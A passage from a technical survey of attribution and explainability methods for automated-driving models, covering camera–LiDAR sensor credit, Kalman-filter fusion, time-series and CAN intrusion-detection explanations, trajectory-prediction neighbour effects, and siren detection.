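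This check tests whether the box fits the echoes, and it needs no access to the network. It isn't an attribution, so it can't detect when a network predicts a good box for a bad reason. It is also probably less accurate when only one side of the car is visible, and Engert and colleagues tuned its settings to a single sensor.

*What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (2026) tests networks that generate radar signals from recordings of body movement. If every part of the body moves 10% faster, the radar frequency shift must also grow by 10%. The same rule could test an attribution. When a simulated pedestrian walks 10% faster, the speeds highlighted in the range-Doppler map should rise by about 10%. If the highlights stay in the same rows, the network or the attribution method is probably responding to fixed positions in the map instead of the pedestrian's motion.

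## Camera and LiDAR together: which sensor succeeds where

Many vehicles feed camera images and LiDAR points into a single detector. In a common design, the network turns both into feature maps seen from above (a bird's-eye view), stacks them, and detects objects from the result. Yeong and colleagues call this mid-level fusion, because the network merges features instead of raw data or finished bounding boxes. When such a detector detects a pedestrian at the kerb, an engineer may want to know whether it relied on the image, the laser points or both. If it relied mostly on the LiDAR, for example, fog is a bigger worry. Separate heatmaps over the image and the point cloud don't answer this, because software usually scales each to its own maximum.

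### Each sensor as a player

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, compute Shapley values with whole types of data, such as text and images, as the players. For a camera and a LiDAR, the LiDAR's value is

φ(LiDAR) = ½[v(LiDAR) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(camera)]

Suppose the detector's confidence in the pedestrian is 0.90 with both sensors, 0.70 with LiDAR alone, 0.40 with the camera alone and 0 with neither. Each sensor's credit is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the other sensor, so the LiDAR gets ½(0.70 + 0.50) = 0.60 and the camera gets ½(0.40 + 0.20) = 0.30. Hu and colleagues also define a cooperation score, v(both) − v(LiDAR) − v(camera) + v(neither), where v is the detector's confidence with those sensors. The score here is −0.20, and a negative score means the sensors partly supply the same evidence.

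This takes only four model runs. Treating six cameras and a LiDAR as seven separate players would take 128.

The same formula can describe a whole detector if v is the detector's accuracy. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) and *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on nuScenes with one sensor removed at a time. Both measured mean average precision (mAP), which averages detection accuracy over the object classes on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns below apply the Shapley formula to their results, with v set to 0 when neither sensor is present.

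| Detector | Both | LiDAR alone | Camera alone | Shapley value, LiDAR | Shapley value, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 61.55 | 5.35 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 | 49.55 | 18.75 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 | 46.85 | 23.45 |

BEVFusion-MIT's score of zero without LiDAR, shown in the first row, may reflect the unusual input more than the role of images in normal driving. The images contain plenty of information, since a camera-only detector reaches 32.6 on the same scenes. But BEVFusion-MIT was never trained without LiDAR, so an empty point cloud gives its later layers a combination of features unlike any in training. Park and colleagues found the same collapse in several other fusion detectors. CMT kept more than half of its accuracy because its developers randomly masked sensors during training.

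Grace-BEV, the addition by Zhang and colleagues, includes a path for image features that needs no LiDAR. They also blanked the LiDAR in a quarter of the training samples and the cameras in another quarter. When they removed the LiDAR and forced all image features through the older path, which uses LiDAR depth to place them in the scene, mAP fell to zero again. With the new path, it was 31.6. Removing the LiDAR from a network that relies on the older path therefore also disables much of the camera's contribution, and the Shapley calculation attributes both losses to the LiDAR.

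Retraining with missing sensors makes the Shapley values easier to trust, but the values then describe the retrained network rather than the original. Retraining can also reduce detection accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained BEVFusion-MIT with missing sensors but without their additions, its mAP with both sensors dropped from 66.9 to 56.1.

The data used to replace a missing sensor can also affect the explanation. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) compares two replacements for missing types of medical data, the training average and values drawn from other participants, which can give different results. In a vehicle, the average camera image is a grey blur, and a LiDAR point cloud from another street doesn't match the camera image.

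### Splitting a prediction inside the network

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* separates the sensors' contributions without running the original network on incomplete data. The method first runs the network with all sensors and records how each activation and normalisation layer behaves. It then freezes that behaviour, which makes the network linear, and passes each sensor's features through separately. The output splits exactly into a camera part, a LiDAR part and a bias part. If *a* in the earlier neuron max(0, 2*a* + *b* − 1) came from the LiDAR and *b* from the camera, the LiDAR part would be 2, the camera part 1 and the bias part −1, as with LRP.

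The researchers tested the separation by replacing one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene and checking whether the other sensor's part stayed the same. When they replaced the LiDAR scan, the old and new camera parts had a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.71 for SHAP. A frozen linear network guarantees this perfect correlation, but in the real network the value of an image may well depend on what the LiDAR adds.

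The bias part can also show traces of vehicles by itself, because both sensors affect which neurons are active and some of their information ends up there. Attention layers are another problem, because they multiply camera features by LiDAR features and the product can't be attributed to either sensor alone.

Two other approaches use quantities that the network already computes. *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from AITHENA, an EU project on explainable AI for automated vehicles. The tool uses attention weights to estimate how much each camera and the LiDAR contributed to a detection. The tool has the same weakness as EIVE, since attention doesn't show what raised the score.

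In Park and colleagues' own detector, MoME, a router sends each object query to one of three decoders, which use the camera, the LiDAR or both. On undamaged data, 94% of queries went to the combined decoder, 6% to the camera decoder and none to the LiDAR decoder. The router's choice accurately shows which features the decoder used, but for the 94% of queries that used both sensors, it doesn't show which one the detection relied on more. Park and colleagues also trained the router to recognise which sensor they had switched off, so its choices may be weak evidence of which working sensor suits an object best.

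### Which detector finds the object?

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) study when each sensor is enough by itself, without looking inside the fusion network. They run a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a LiDAR-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same scenes. An object counts as found if the detector's box overlaps the labelled box, seen from above, with an IoU above 0.3. They then sort the objects by which detectors found them: both, camera only, LiDAR only or neither. The database contains about 400,000 objects, 187,544 from nuScenes and the rest from Waymo and KITTI.

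Cao and colleagues then fit a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It predicts an object's label from its distance, direction, number of LiDAR points, category, volume and visibility. They explain the model with Shapley values, filling in absent features only from objects in the same distance band. Otherwise, the calculation might give a pedestrian 45 metres away the hundreds of LiDAR points of a much closer truck.

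The bands also change what the scores explain. Suppose the model predicts a 0.80 probability that both detectors will miss a pedestrian at 60 metres. In nuScenes, both miss 31% of all objects but 58% of those beyond 50 metres. If the model's average predictions match these rates, ordinary Shapley values divide up the difference between 0.80 and 0.31, which is 0.49 and probably due largely to distance. The banded values divide up the 0.22 between 0.80 and 0.58, and explain why this pedestrian is harder to find than other distant objects.

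| Objects in nuScenes | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cones | 16.8% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 38.7% |
| Bicycles | 14.2% | 18.5% | 21.3% | 46.0% |
| Pedestrians | 13.7% | 20.8% | 28.4% | 37.1% |
| Cars | 5.3% | 19.6% | 52.1% | 23.0% |
| Trucks | 2.9% | 24.2% | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| Up to 10 m away | 10.4% | 13.5% | 70.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 11.3% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 19.7% |
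| 30 to 50 m | 7.7% | 26.9% | 30.2% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 3.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 58.3% |

Of the cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of the trucks. Cones are the only class in the table where the camera detector found more objects in total than the LiDAR detector, 47.0% against 44.5%. Cao and colleagues conclude that an object's size, not its range, decides which sensor detects it. That seems too strong, since the camera-only share also varies with range, falling from 11.3% at 10 to 30 metres to 3.8% beyond 50 metres.

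They attribute the peak at 10 to 30 metres to LiDAR points thinning out while the image is still sharp enough to show small objects. But the peak is only 0.9 points above the nearest band. Among objects that only one detector found, the camera's share is highest within 10 metres, at 44%, and falls to 33% in the next band. The figures do support their broader point that LiDAR isn't always the better sensor at short range.

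*SparseFusion* (2023) describes a fusion detector with separate camera and LiDAR branches. The camera branch was useful for distant objects, where LiDAR points are sparse, and for classes such as cars and construction vehicles.

The matching rule may explain some of this difference. At an IoU threshold of 0.3, the predicted box for a 40 cm wide cone can be off by only about 20 cm in one direction, while the box for a 7-metre truck can be off by almost 4 metres along its length. Distance is hard to judge from an image, so StreamPETR may detect a distant cone but place it too inaccurately to count as a match. The standard nuScenes score instead uses the distance between box centres, with the same limits of 0.5 to 4 metres for every class. Relabelling the objects by that rule would help separate missed objects from misplaced ones.

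### What the distance bands add

Over all objects, the number of LiDAR points has the largest Shapley values, followed by distance and category. The leading feature changes with distance from the car. Up to 10 metres it is the number of points, from 10 to 30 metres it is category, from 30 to 50 metres it is volume, and beyond 50 metres it is distance. The overall ranking therefore overstates the role of distance close to the car, where it ranks fourth.

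The change from category to volume may not mean much, because the two largely measure the same thing. Distance may lead in the last band partly because that band has no upper limit, so distances vary more within it. Cao and colleagues moved the boundaries and got the same order of leading features, but the last band still had no upper limit.

They also replaced the three highest-scored features with their averages in the band. The model's predictions changed 5% to 34% more than when they chose the features using conditional Shapley values computed over all distances. They acknowledge that this test favours their method, since the replacement values come from the same bands.

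The LiDAR detector found a larger share of objects than the camera detector, by 7 percentage points in front of the car and by 20 points behind it. Cao and colleagues suspect that the gap is larger behind the car because the rear camera in nuScenes has a wider lens. If so, the pattern is specific to that car's camera setup and does not apply to cameras in general.

The percentages depend heavily on the two detectors. The camera-only share of pedestrians was 6.4% with an older camera detector, FCOS3D, and 13.7% with StreamPETR. It exceeded the share for cars with every camera detector tested, and also on KITTI and Waymo, so the ranking of classes is more reliable than the percentages. The boosted-tree model is also weakest on the camera-only label, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.45, compared with 0.74 for LiDAR only, so its explanations of camera-only detections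 are less trustworthy. The labels cover only annotated objects, so they don't show which sensor causes false alarms, and the features leave out weather and lighting.

### Using the result in a fusion detector

Cao and colleagues turn the pattern into a reliability map, which predicts the share of objects each sensor would find in each cell. The fusion network uses the map before it has found any objects, so the predictions are based only on distance, direction and local point density. An added layer combines each predicted share, S, with a score computed from that sensor's features, then scales the features by the resulting weights. If the feature scores are equal, the weights are proportional to S^λ, where the network learns λ. For example, if λ is also 1, predicted shares of 0.4 for the camera and 0.6 for the LiDAR give weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

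The map raised mAP by 1.3 points for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion and 0.4 for FUTR3D. For GAFusion, which already adapts its fusion to the scene, the 0.1-point gain was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning BEVFusion the same way without the map raised mAP by 0.3 points, and using a random map lowered it by 0.2. The map therefore seems to contain useful information, though the gains are small.

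However, this doesn't show what a given fusion network computed. If only StreamPETR found a cone, BEVFusion may still have detected it because of a few LiDAR points that were too weak for TransFusion-L to use alone. One could test how well the labels apply to a fusion network by computing sensor-level Shapley values for the camera-only objects in a detector trained with missing sensors, such as CMT. If LiDAR got most of the credit, the labels would be a poor guide to which sensor that network relied on.

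### Fusion after detection

Some vehicles merge the sensors later, after each has produced its own list of objects. Aranjuelo and colleagues describe an explainable version from AITHENA that uses a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where each tracked object should be, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

correction = K × r, where r = measurement − prediction

The gain K is larger for a sensor that is modelled as more precise. Suppose the filter predicts a car 50 metres ahead, and the radar, with a gain of 0.8, measures 50.5. The correction is 0.4 metres, so the estimate becomes 50.4. If the camera then measures 52.4 with a gain of 0.1, the correction is 0.2 metres. The radar moved the estimate twice as far, although the camera's measurement was further from the estimate. Unlike Shapley values, these corrections don't require simulating a missing sensor, because the filter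 already computes them to fuse the measurements.

The software also computes a conflict score by dividing each squared difference r² by the variance the filter expects for it, then adding the results for all sensors. With variances of 1 for the radar and 1.6 for the camera, the conflict score in the example is 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

The AITHENA team tested this with a radar and a Mobileye camera, not with LiDAR, although the software supports it. The score exceeded 2 in 26.5% of frames when following a car, in 26.6% when the car ahead left the lane, and in no frames when a car cut in. But if the filter's variances are right, each measured quantity should add about 1 to the score on average, so the score for two sensors can easily exceed 2 without a real conflict. Scores above 4 are more informative, and they occurred only when the car ahead left the lane, in 23.9% of frames. Aranjuelo and colleagues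 link those high scores to the camera's larger uncertainty beyond 80 metres.

The filter predicts each sensor's measurement by assuming constant speed, then compares the prediction with the actual measurement. If the car ahead brakes, both sensors can be right and still produce a high score, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that their measurements conflict. The corrections also can't explain why the camera's network reported a car, so an engineer still needs an attribution method for the camera detector.

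## Time series: vehicle signals and the motion of other road users

Tracking turns a series of detections into a time series of positions, such as where a cyclist is ten times a second. The vehicle's own signals, from the CAN bus and from inertial and position sensors, are also time series. One model may search these signals for faults and forged messages, while another uses the tracks of surrounding road users to predict where the cyclist will be in a few seconds.

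An attribution for a time series has to identify both a channel and a moment. If brake pressure mattered to a skid alarm for only half a second of a five-second window, an attribution that gives just "brake pressure" leaves out when it mattered.

### Four baselines for one braking signal

Suppose a model calculates how much a car slowed down over one second as f = v₁ − v₂. If the speed readings are 20 and then 14 metres per second, the output is 6. To score the readings, the engineer replaces an absent reading with its value in a baseline. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this approach Baseline Shapley. Because the model is linear, occlusion and integrated gradients give the same scores.

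| Baseline | Score of first reading | Score of second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still (0 m/s) | 20 | −14 |
| Mean of the window (17 m/s) | 3 | 3 |
| Steady driving at 20 m/s | 0 | 6 |
| Steady driving at 14 m/s | 6 | 0 |

Every row sums to 6 and the model outputs 0 on all four baselines, so completeness doesn't help in choosing the right baseline, and neither does the usual advice to pick one with an output near zero. The zero baseline gives the oddest result, because the second reading then counts as evidence against braking. Steady driving at 20 metres per second seems the most useful baseline here, because it compares the car with one that never braked.

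Preprocessing can also change what zero means. Rezaei and Liu (2024) note in *Explanation Space* that software often shifts each time series to a mean of zero before the model receives it. An engineer who then chooses a zero baseline is using the baseline in the second row of the table, perhaps without knowing it.

Their remedy is to explain the same model using transformed inputs. If a reversible function F turns the input x into z, the model M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z)) gives the same output for z as M gives for x, and any attribution method can score the entries of z. For the braking car, z could be the starting speed and the change in speed, 20 and −6. With a zero baseline, the starting speed scores 0 and the change scores 6, because zero now means that nothing changed. This works well for signals whose changes matter. It would work less well for a slowly leaking tyre, because if the pressure is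 low throughout the window, only the first entry, the starting pressure, reflects that.

### Scoring stretches of time

Neighbouring readings carry nearly the same information, so removing one at a time may change nothing, as with hiding only one of the pedestrian's two legs. Researchers therefore score blocks of readings. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) uses an occlusion test that replaces one channel over several time steps with a reference value for that channel, and gives every reading in the block the same score. With eight signals and 50 time steps, grouping the 400 readings into half-second, five-step blocks leaves 80 blocks to score.

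*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight ways of cutting a series into segments for SHAP. The number of segments mattered more than where the cuts fell, and equal-length segments did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods. Zero and average backgrounds mostly gave similar results, and the average was better in the few cases where they differed substantially. The choice of background therefore mattered less than the braking example suggests, but the two backgrounds are the same for any series already centred on zero.

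*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) also groups the channels, so speed, brake pressure and deceleration could share one score for a stretch of time. On four datasets, masking the parts it scored highest raised the prediction error more than masking the parts other methods scored highest. According to the paper, its tests on synthetic data may favour the method, because the planted patterns were also groups of channels over segments. To find out whether the pressure or the speed set off an alarm, an engineer would still need to split the group.

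### The right moment but the wrong channel

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can identify both the channels and the times that contain the evidence for a prediction. They generated 70 synthetic datasets so that they knew where the evidence was. Each sample had 50 channels and 50 time steps of noise or wave-like signal. They added 1 to certain channels at certain times for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The altered region could be a box in the middle, a box that moved between samples, a few channels for most of the time, or most channels for a short time.

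They applied ten attribution methods, plus random scores as a control, to recurrent networks, transformers and temporal convolutional networks, which slide filters along the time axis. The results cover only models with an accuracy above 95%. The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every channel in them. The quality of the scores depended more on the type of network than on the attribution method. For the LSTM, a common recurrent network, masking the highest-scored readings did not clearly reduce accuracy more than masking random ones.

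When an ordinary image network received the same table as a picture, its maps picked out the right cells. Maps for a temporal network were also clear when it received the table as one long channel. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from mixing time and channels, but leave the exact mechanism open. For plain gradients, the first layer may explain part of it. If that layer combines all channels at time t with fixed weights wₖᵢ, the gradient for channel i is Σₖ wₖᵢδₖ(t), where δₖ(t) is the gradient arriving at the layer's k-th unit. A large δ at an important moment then raises the scores of all channels with sizeable weights, whatever values those channels have.

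Their correction, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Mask all channels at one time step, recompute the attribution, and add up how much the scores changed. Repeat this for every time step.
2. At each time step whose total exceeds a threshold, mask one channel at a time and measure the change in the same way.
3. Multiply the two totals to get the score for that channel at that time.

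For a temporal convolutional network with plain gradients, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.331 to 0.399 with the fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 with the moving box. The gains are clear, but the maps were still far from accurate. A 50-by-50 input needs up to 2,550 extra attributions if every time step passes the threshold. The procedure also masks with zeros, which is harmless for synthetic signals centred on zero but brings back the baseline problem for a speed signal.

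Later work has questioned the tests as well as the methods. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) observe in *TIMING* that removing many readings at once lets opposite effects cancel. If one reading raises a probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves the probability unchanged. They instead remove readings one after another and add up the absolute changes, which gives 0.6.

On hospital records, plain integrated gradients scored 0.342 on this measure, while three newer methods designed for time series scored between 0.013 and 0.204. Jang and colleagues' variant, which keeps random stretches of the series at their real values while fading the rest, scored 0.366. Their test replaced removed readings with zero, which is also the baseline for integrated gradients. In a second comparison, replacing them with averages lowered integrated gradients' score from 0.549 to 0.243, though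 it still beat the three newer methods.

The ranking reverses when the aim is to recover planted evidence. On one synthetic dataset, integrated gradients had a recall of 0.433, compared with 0.851 for ContraLSP, one of the methods that did badly on the hospital records. Jang and colleagues note that a model need not use the planted evidence, so low recall doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) found a similar disagreement between masking tests and known evidence even with a single channel. Ismail and colleagues' warning about ordinary methods still seems sound, but nobody has a replacement that does well on both tests.

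### Intrusion and anomaly detection

A CAN message consists mainly of an identifier and up to eight data bytes. According to *CANShield* (2022), those bytes usually hold several signals in different formats, plus some unused bits. Tyree, Bridges and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Shape of CAN Data for In-Vehicle Intrusion Detection*, add that there is no common mapping from messages to functions. A score for "byte 4" therefore means little until someone has decoded the message.

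*CANGuard* (2026) computes SHAP values for the eight data bytes of each CAN message, which are inputs to a network that detects attacks in the public CICIoV2024 dataset. The fifth and sixth bytes (DATA_4 and DATA_5) had the highest average scores, and the first three had low ones. The paper links this to the spoofing attacks, which alter specific bytes to fake the speed, engine revolutions or steering. If so, the ranking reflects which bytes these attackers chose to alter, and the network might miss an attack on another byte. Averaging over all messages also mixes signals, because the same byte can hold speed in one message and steering in another. Separate rankings for each message identifier would be easier to interpret.

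*Transforming In-Vehicle Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) uses SHAP to compare a large detector with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The mean SHAP values for the message identifier were:

| Attack | Large detector | Small detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (random messages) | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Fake engine revolutions | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Fake steering | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Fake accelerator | 0.37 | 0.30 |

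The small detector's SHAP values are 79% to 83% of the large detector's in every row. The paper concludes that the small detector relies less on particular features, but it could equally be less confident overall, which would give SHAP a smaller total to divide among the features. Dividing each value by the total over all features would show whether the small detector relies on different evidence.

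Some researchers use attributions to choose a detector's inputs. In *XAI-based Feature Ensemble for Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Nazat and Abdallah (2024) used two datasets. VeReMi contains simulated messages between vehicles, with an attacker who falsifies positions and speeds. Sensor contains readings from ten sensors that monitor things such as message frequency and speed. They trained six kinds of model and ranked each model's features with three explanation tools, SHAP, LIME and DALEX. They then counted how often each feature ranked near the top, and trained three more models on the features that did so most often.

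The best accuracy was 82% on both datasets. The combined list did about as well as the lists from single methods, and sometimes better. Nazat and Abdallah combine the methods partly because their rankings can conflict, but counting votes doesn't show which ranking is faithful. Their comparison between attribution methods also doesn't show whether any of them chooses features better than a simple statistic, such as each feature's correlation with the label.

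SHAP and LIME must run a model many times to explain each alarm, and *X-SPUR* (2026) warns that this can delay detection in a moving vehicle. Its detector for automotive Ethernet learns to predict each part of normal traffic from what came before, then scores each part by its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In base 2, a value scores 1 if its probability was 1/2 and 10 if it was 1/1,024. The scores that trigger the alarm also identify a field and a time step, so no separate explanation method is needed. X-CANIDS, an earlier system for CAN signals, similarly ranks signals by how badly its detector reconstructs them.

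These scores faithfully show where the detector found something unusual, which may not be where the attacker interfered. After a forged speed of zero, the next genuine reading of 60 km/h could score just as high. An investigator should probably start with the first high score in a cluster rather than the highest.

### Do other road users affect the prediction?

A trajectory predictor receives the recent tracks of all road users, often with a map, and outputs several possible paths for one of them. Whole road users are the natural parts of this input to score for their influence on the prediction. Deleting one from a list of tracks is also much cleaner than painting a van out of a photograph, as researchers do for planners that take images as input.

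Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, computed Shapley values for the target's own past and for each neighbour. They explained the prediction error instead of the predicted path, so a neighbour scores well only if it makes the prediction more accurate. Computing the error requires the true future, so the method works only on recordings. They left out a neighbour by removing it from the scene, and the target's own past by replacing it with that of a road user standing still.

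Makansi and colleagues take the highest neighbour score in each scene and average those scores, because the neighbours change from scene to scene and an average for "neighbour 3" would be meaningless. As a control, they add a random road user from another time or scene.

On two collections of mainly pedestrian tracks and on nuScenes, the neighbours' score was close to zero and nearly the same as the random road user's. Trajectron++, one of the predictors, had a minADE of 0.49 on nuScenes both with and without neighbours. This error measure is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest predicted path. On recordings of professional basketball, removing the other players and the ball raised the error from 4.86 to 6.62, so the same design can learn interactions when the data contain enough of them.

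A near-zero average could mean that most drivers continue as before, so neighbours add little information, or that the model ignores a neighbour even when it matters. Scoring only scenes in which somebody had to give way would distinguish between these explanations.

### Removing road users who do not matter

In *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), five annotators watched each 20-second scene from the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded tracks. They marked every road user who might influence the driver of the recording vehicle, and one vote was enough to label a road user "causal". On average, only 13% of road users were labelled causal. Of these, 24% had been marked by just one annotator, which shows how subjective the labels are.

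The researchers then deleted all the others and ran the predictors again. The right path for the recording vehicle should stay the same, so a robust prediction should too. They averaged the absolute change in error across scenes.

| Predictor | Error, original (m) | Error after deletion (m) | Mean absolute change per scene (m) | Change as share of original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
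| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The average error rose by only 3% to 6%, because the predictions improved in many scenes, including 43% of scenes with MultiPath++. This helps reconcile the result with that of Makansi and colleagues. A neighbour that reduces the error of one prediction by 20 centimetres and increases that of another by the same amount has no effect on the average error, although it changes both predictions.

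The number of deletions also affects the error. Averaged over all models, deleting every irrelevant road user changed the error by 0.131 metres per scene, nearly as much as the 0.145 metres for deleting the relevant ones. But there are many more irrelevant road users, and when the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, the irrelevant ones changed the error by only 0.051 metres. So the models do distinguish between the two groups, and some of the sensitivity probably comes from unusually empty scenes. In some examples, the predicted path broke the rules of the road layout after the deletions, which suggests that the model had used parked cars to work out where it could drive.

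Randomly dropping stationary road users during training reduced the average error of a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all road users from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. The change per scene also fell, from 0.226 to 0.183. Because both fell, the change as a share of the error improved only from 25.1% to 22.3%.

Other researchers have reused the labels. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) deletes irrelevant road users to test a predictor that has causal gates on its attention, and *Beyond Simulation* (2025) uses the labels to choose which road users to examine when evaluating simulated traffic. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It holds out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, deletes those road users, and trains on the remaining scenes unaltered. Four predictors, including Wayformer, had 23% to 35% higher error on the held-out scenes.

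It also rose by 6% for a simple predictor that receives neither neighbours nor a map. The deletions can't affect that predictor, so its increase must come from the scenes being harder. It is unclear how much of the other predictors' increase has the same cause, but running them on the held-out scenes with everyone present would show this.

### Which neighbours help?

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) used Shapley values to measure each neighbour's effect on the accuracy of five recent predictors. They then ran each predictor with all neighbours, with only those that had improved accuracy, and with none. The table gives the error in metres.

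| Predictor | Data | All neighbours | Helpful ones only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that harmful neighbours nearly cancel out the benefit of helpful ones. This fits nuScenes, where removing all neighbours raises the error by only 6% to 8%, but not the Waymo data, where the error rises by 24% to 28%. The dataset may therefore explain much of the lack of interaction that Makansi and colleagues found on nuScenes.

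The middle column also overstates the benefit of the helpful neighbours. The researchers identified them using the true future of the same scene, so some of them helped by chance. Even if every neighbour had a random effect, keeping only those that happened to reduce the error would tend to improve the result.

For QEANet, results on which neighbours helped were consistent within a single trained network, but results from five networks with the same design and training data and different random seeds agreed about as often as expected by chance. For MTR, the neighbours that annotators marked as causal were only slightly more likely to help than to harm.

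Yet deleting the causal neighbours changed MTR's error by 62% on average, compared with 13% for deleting the others. The agreement test considers only whether a neighbour helped or harmed the prediction, so a parked car with a negligible effect counts as much as a car cutting in. Weighting each neighbour by the size of its effect might show more agreement on the neighbours that matter most. Until someone checks this, engineers should recompute these attributions whenever they retrain the predictor.

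## Audio: sirens, horns and vehicle noise

Microphones can detect an ambulance's siren before the ambulance is visible to the vehicle's cameras. They can also pick up horns, traffic approaching from behind a building, and faults in the vehicle itself, such as a worn bearing. Cerence, which sells a siren detector for cars, advertises a range of more than 300 metres with built-in microphones and more than 800 metres with external ones. Those ranges may be optimistic. *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (2021), which describes a siren detector built for the open-source driving system Apollo, discarded all recordings from beyond 100 metres because the siren was hardly audible.

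Most audio attribution methods come from research on speech and music, and only a few studies apply them to vehicle sounds.

### From microphone to classifier

*From Large-scale Audio Tagging to Real-Time Explainable Emergency Vehicle Sirens Detection* (Giacomelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) describes a siren detector with a typical design. The detector turns ten seconds of sound, or 320,000 readings, into a spectrogram of 1,001 time windows by 513 frequencies. A bank of filters merges the frequencies into 64 bands on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by using narrow bands for low pitches and wide ones for high pitches. The software takes the logarithm of each value and passes the resulting log-mel spectrogram to a convolutional network, which outputs the probability of a siren.

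Other classifiers take the raw waveform as input, or use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a few dozen numbers that summarise the shape of the spectrum. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), studies of sirens and vehicle faults have explained their models by scoring numerical features. SHAP might show that the third MFCC raised the siren score, but people can't listen to that coefficient. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) points out that even a small decision tree is hard to interpret if its rules refer to MFCCs.

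### A siren over traffic noise

Suppose a siren glides from 600 to 1,200 Hz and back every five seconds, over traffic noise that lies mostly below 500 Hz. In the spectrogram, the siren is a wavy line above a broad band of traffic noise. The siren also has harmonics at whole multiples of its pitch, so a second wavy line runs between 1,200 and 2,400 Hz and a third between 1,800 and 3,600 Hz.

If the detector relies on the siren's glide, a faithful map highlights one or more of the wavy lines and leaves the smear and the gaps between the lines mostly blank. It may highlight only part of a cycle, because one rise in pitch may be enough for the detector. But if all the sirens in the training data were recorded on busy streets, the detector may have learned to rely on traffic noise too, and a faithful map would then also highlight the smear.

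A siren's harmonics cause the same problem for occlusion as the pedestrian's two legs. For example, the model's confidence might be 0.95 on the full recording, 0.93 without the lowest line, 0.94 without the lines above it and 0.05 without any of them. Occlusion then gives the lowest line a score of 0.02 and the lines above it, taken together, 0.01, as if the siren hardly mattered. Their Shapley values are 0.455 and 0.445.

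Even a perfect map can't show whether the detector uses the siren's pitch or the way the pitch changes, because both occupy the same cells. An engineer could test this by replacing the changing pitch with a steady 900 Hz tone and its harmonics. If the confidence stays high, the detector doesn't need the change in pitch and may also react to a reversing alarm.

Moving the siren up the spectrogram changes the ratios between its frequencies as well as its pitch. At the bottom of the glide, the three lines lie at 600, 1,200 and 1,800 Hz. Moving them all up by 200 Hz gives 800, 1,400 and 2,000 Hz, which are no longer in the ratio 1:2:3, so the result sounds more like a bell than a siren. An ambulance approaching at 20 metres per second also sounds higher, but its motion multiplies every frequency by about 1.06, which preserves the ratios.

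Sounds also overlap without hiding each other, which *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) compares to transparent objects in an image. Where the siren overlaps with engine noise, one spectrogram cell contains energy from both, so its score can't be assigned to either.

Silence is also an awkward baseline. The logarithm of zero energy is minus infinity, so the software must substitute a very low number, and a street recording never contains anything that quiet. A sudden silent gap also has sharp edges, which a classifier may treat as the start or end of a sound.

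### What to score

| Unit | What a listener can check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform sample | Very little | One sample is far too short to hear |
| Time-frequency cell | Whether the scores follow the siren's lines | Several sounds can share a cell |
| Time segment | Whether the siren was audible at that moment | Simultaneous sounds stay mixed |
| Separated source | Whether the siren or the engine mattered | The separation may be poor |

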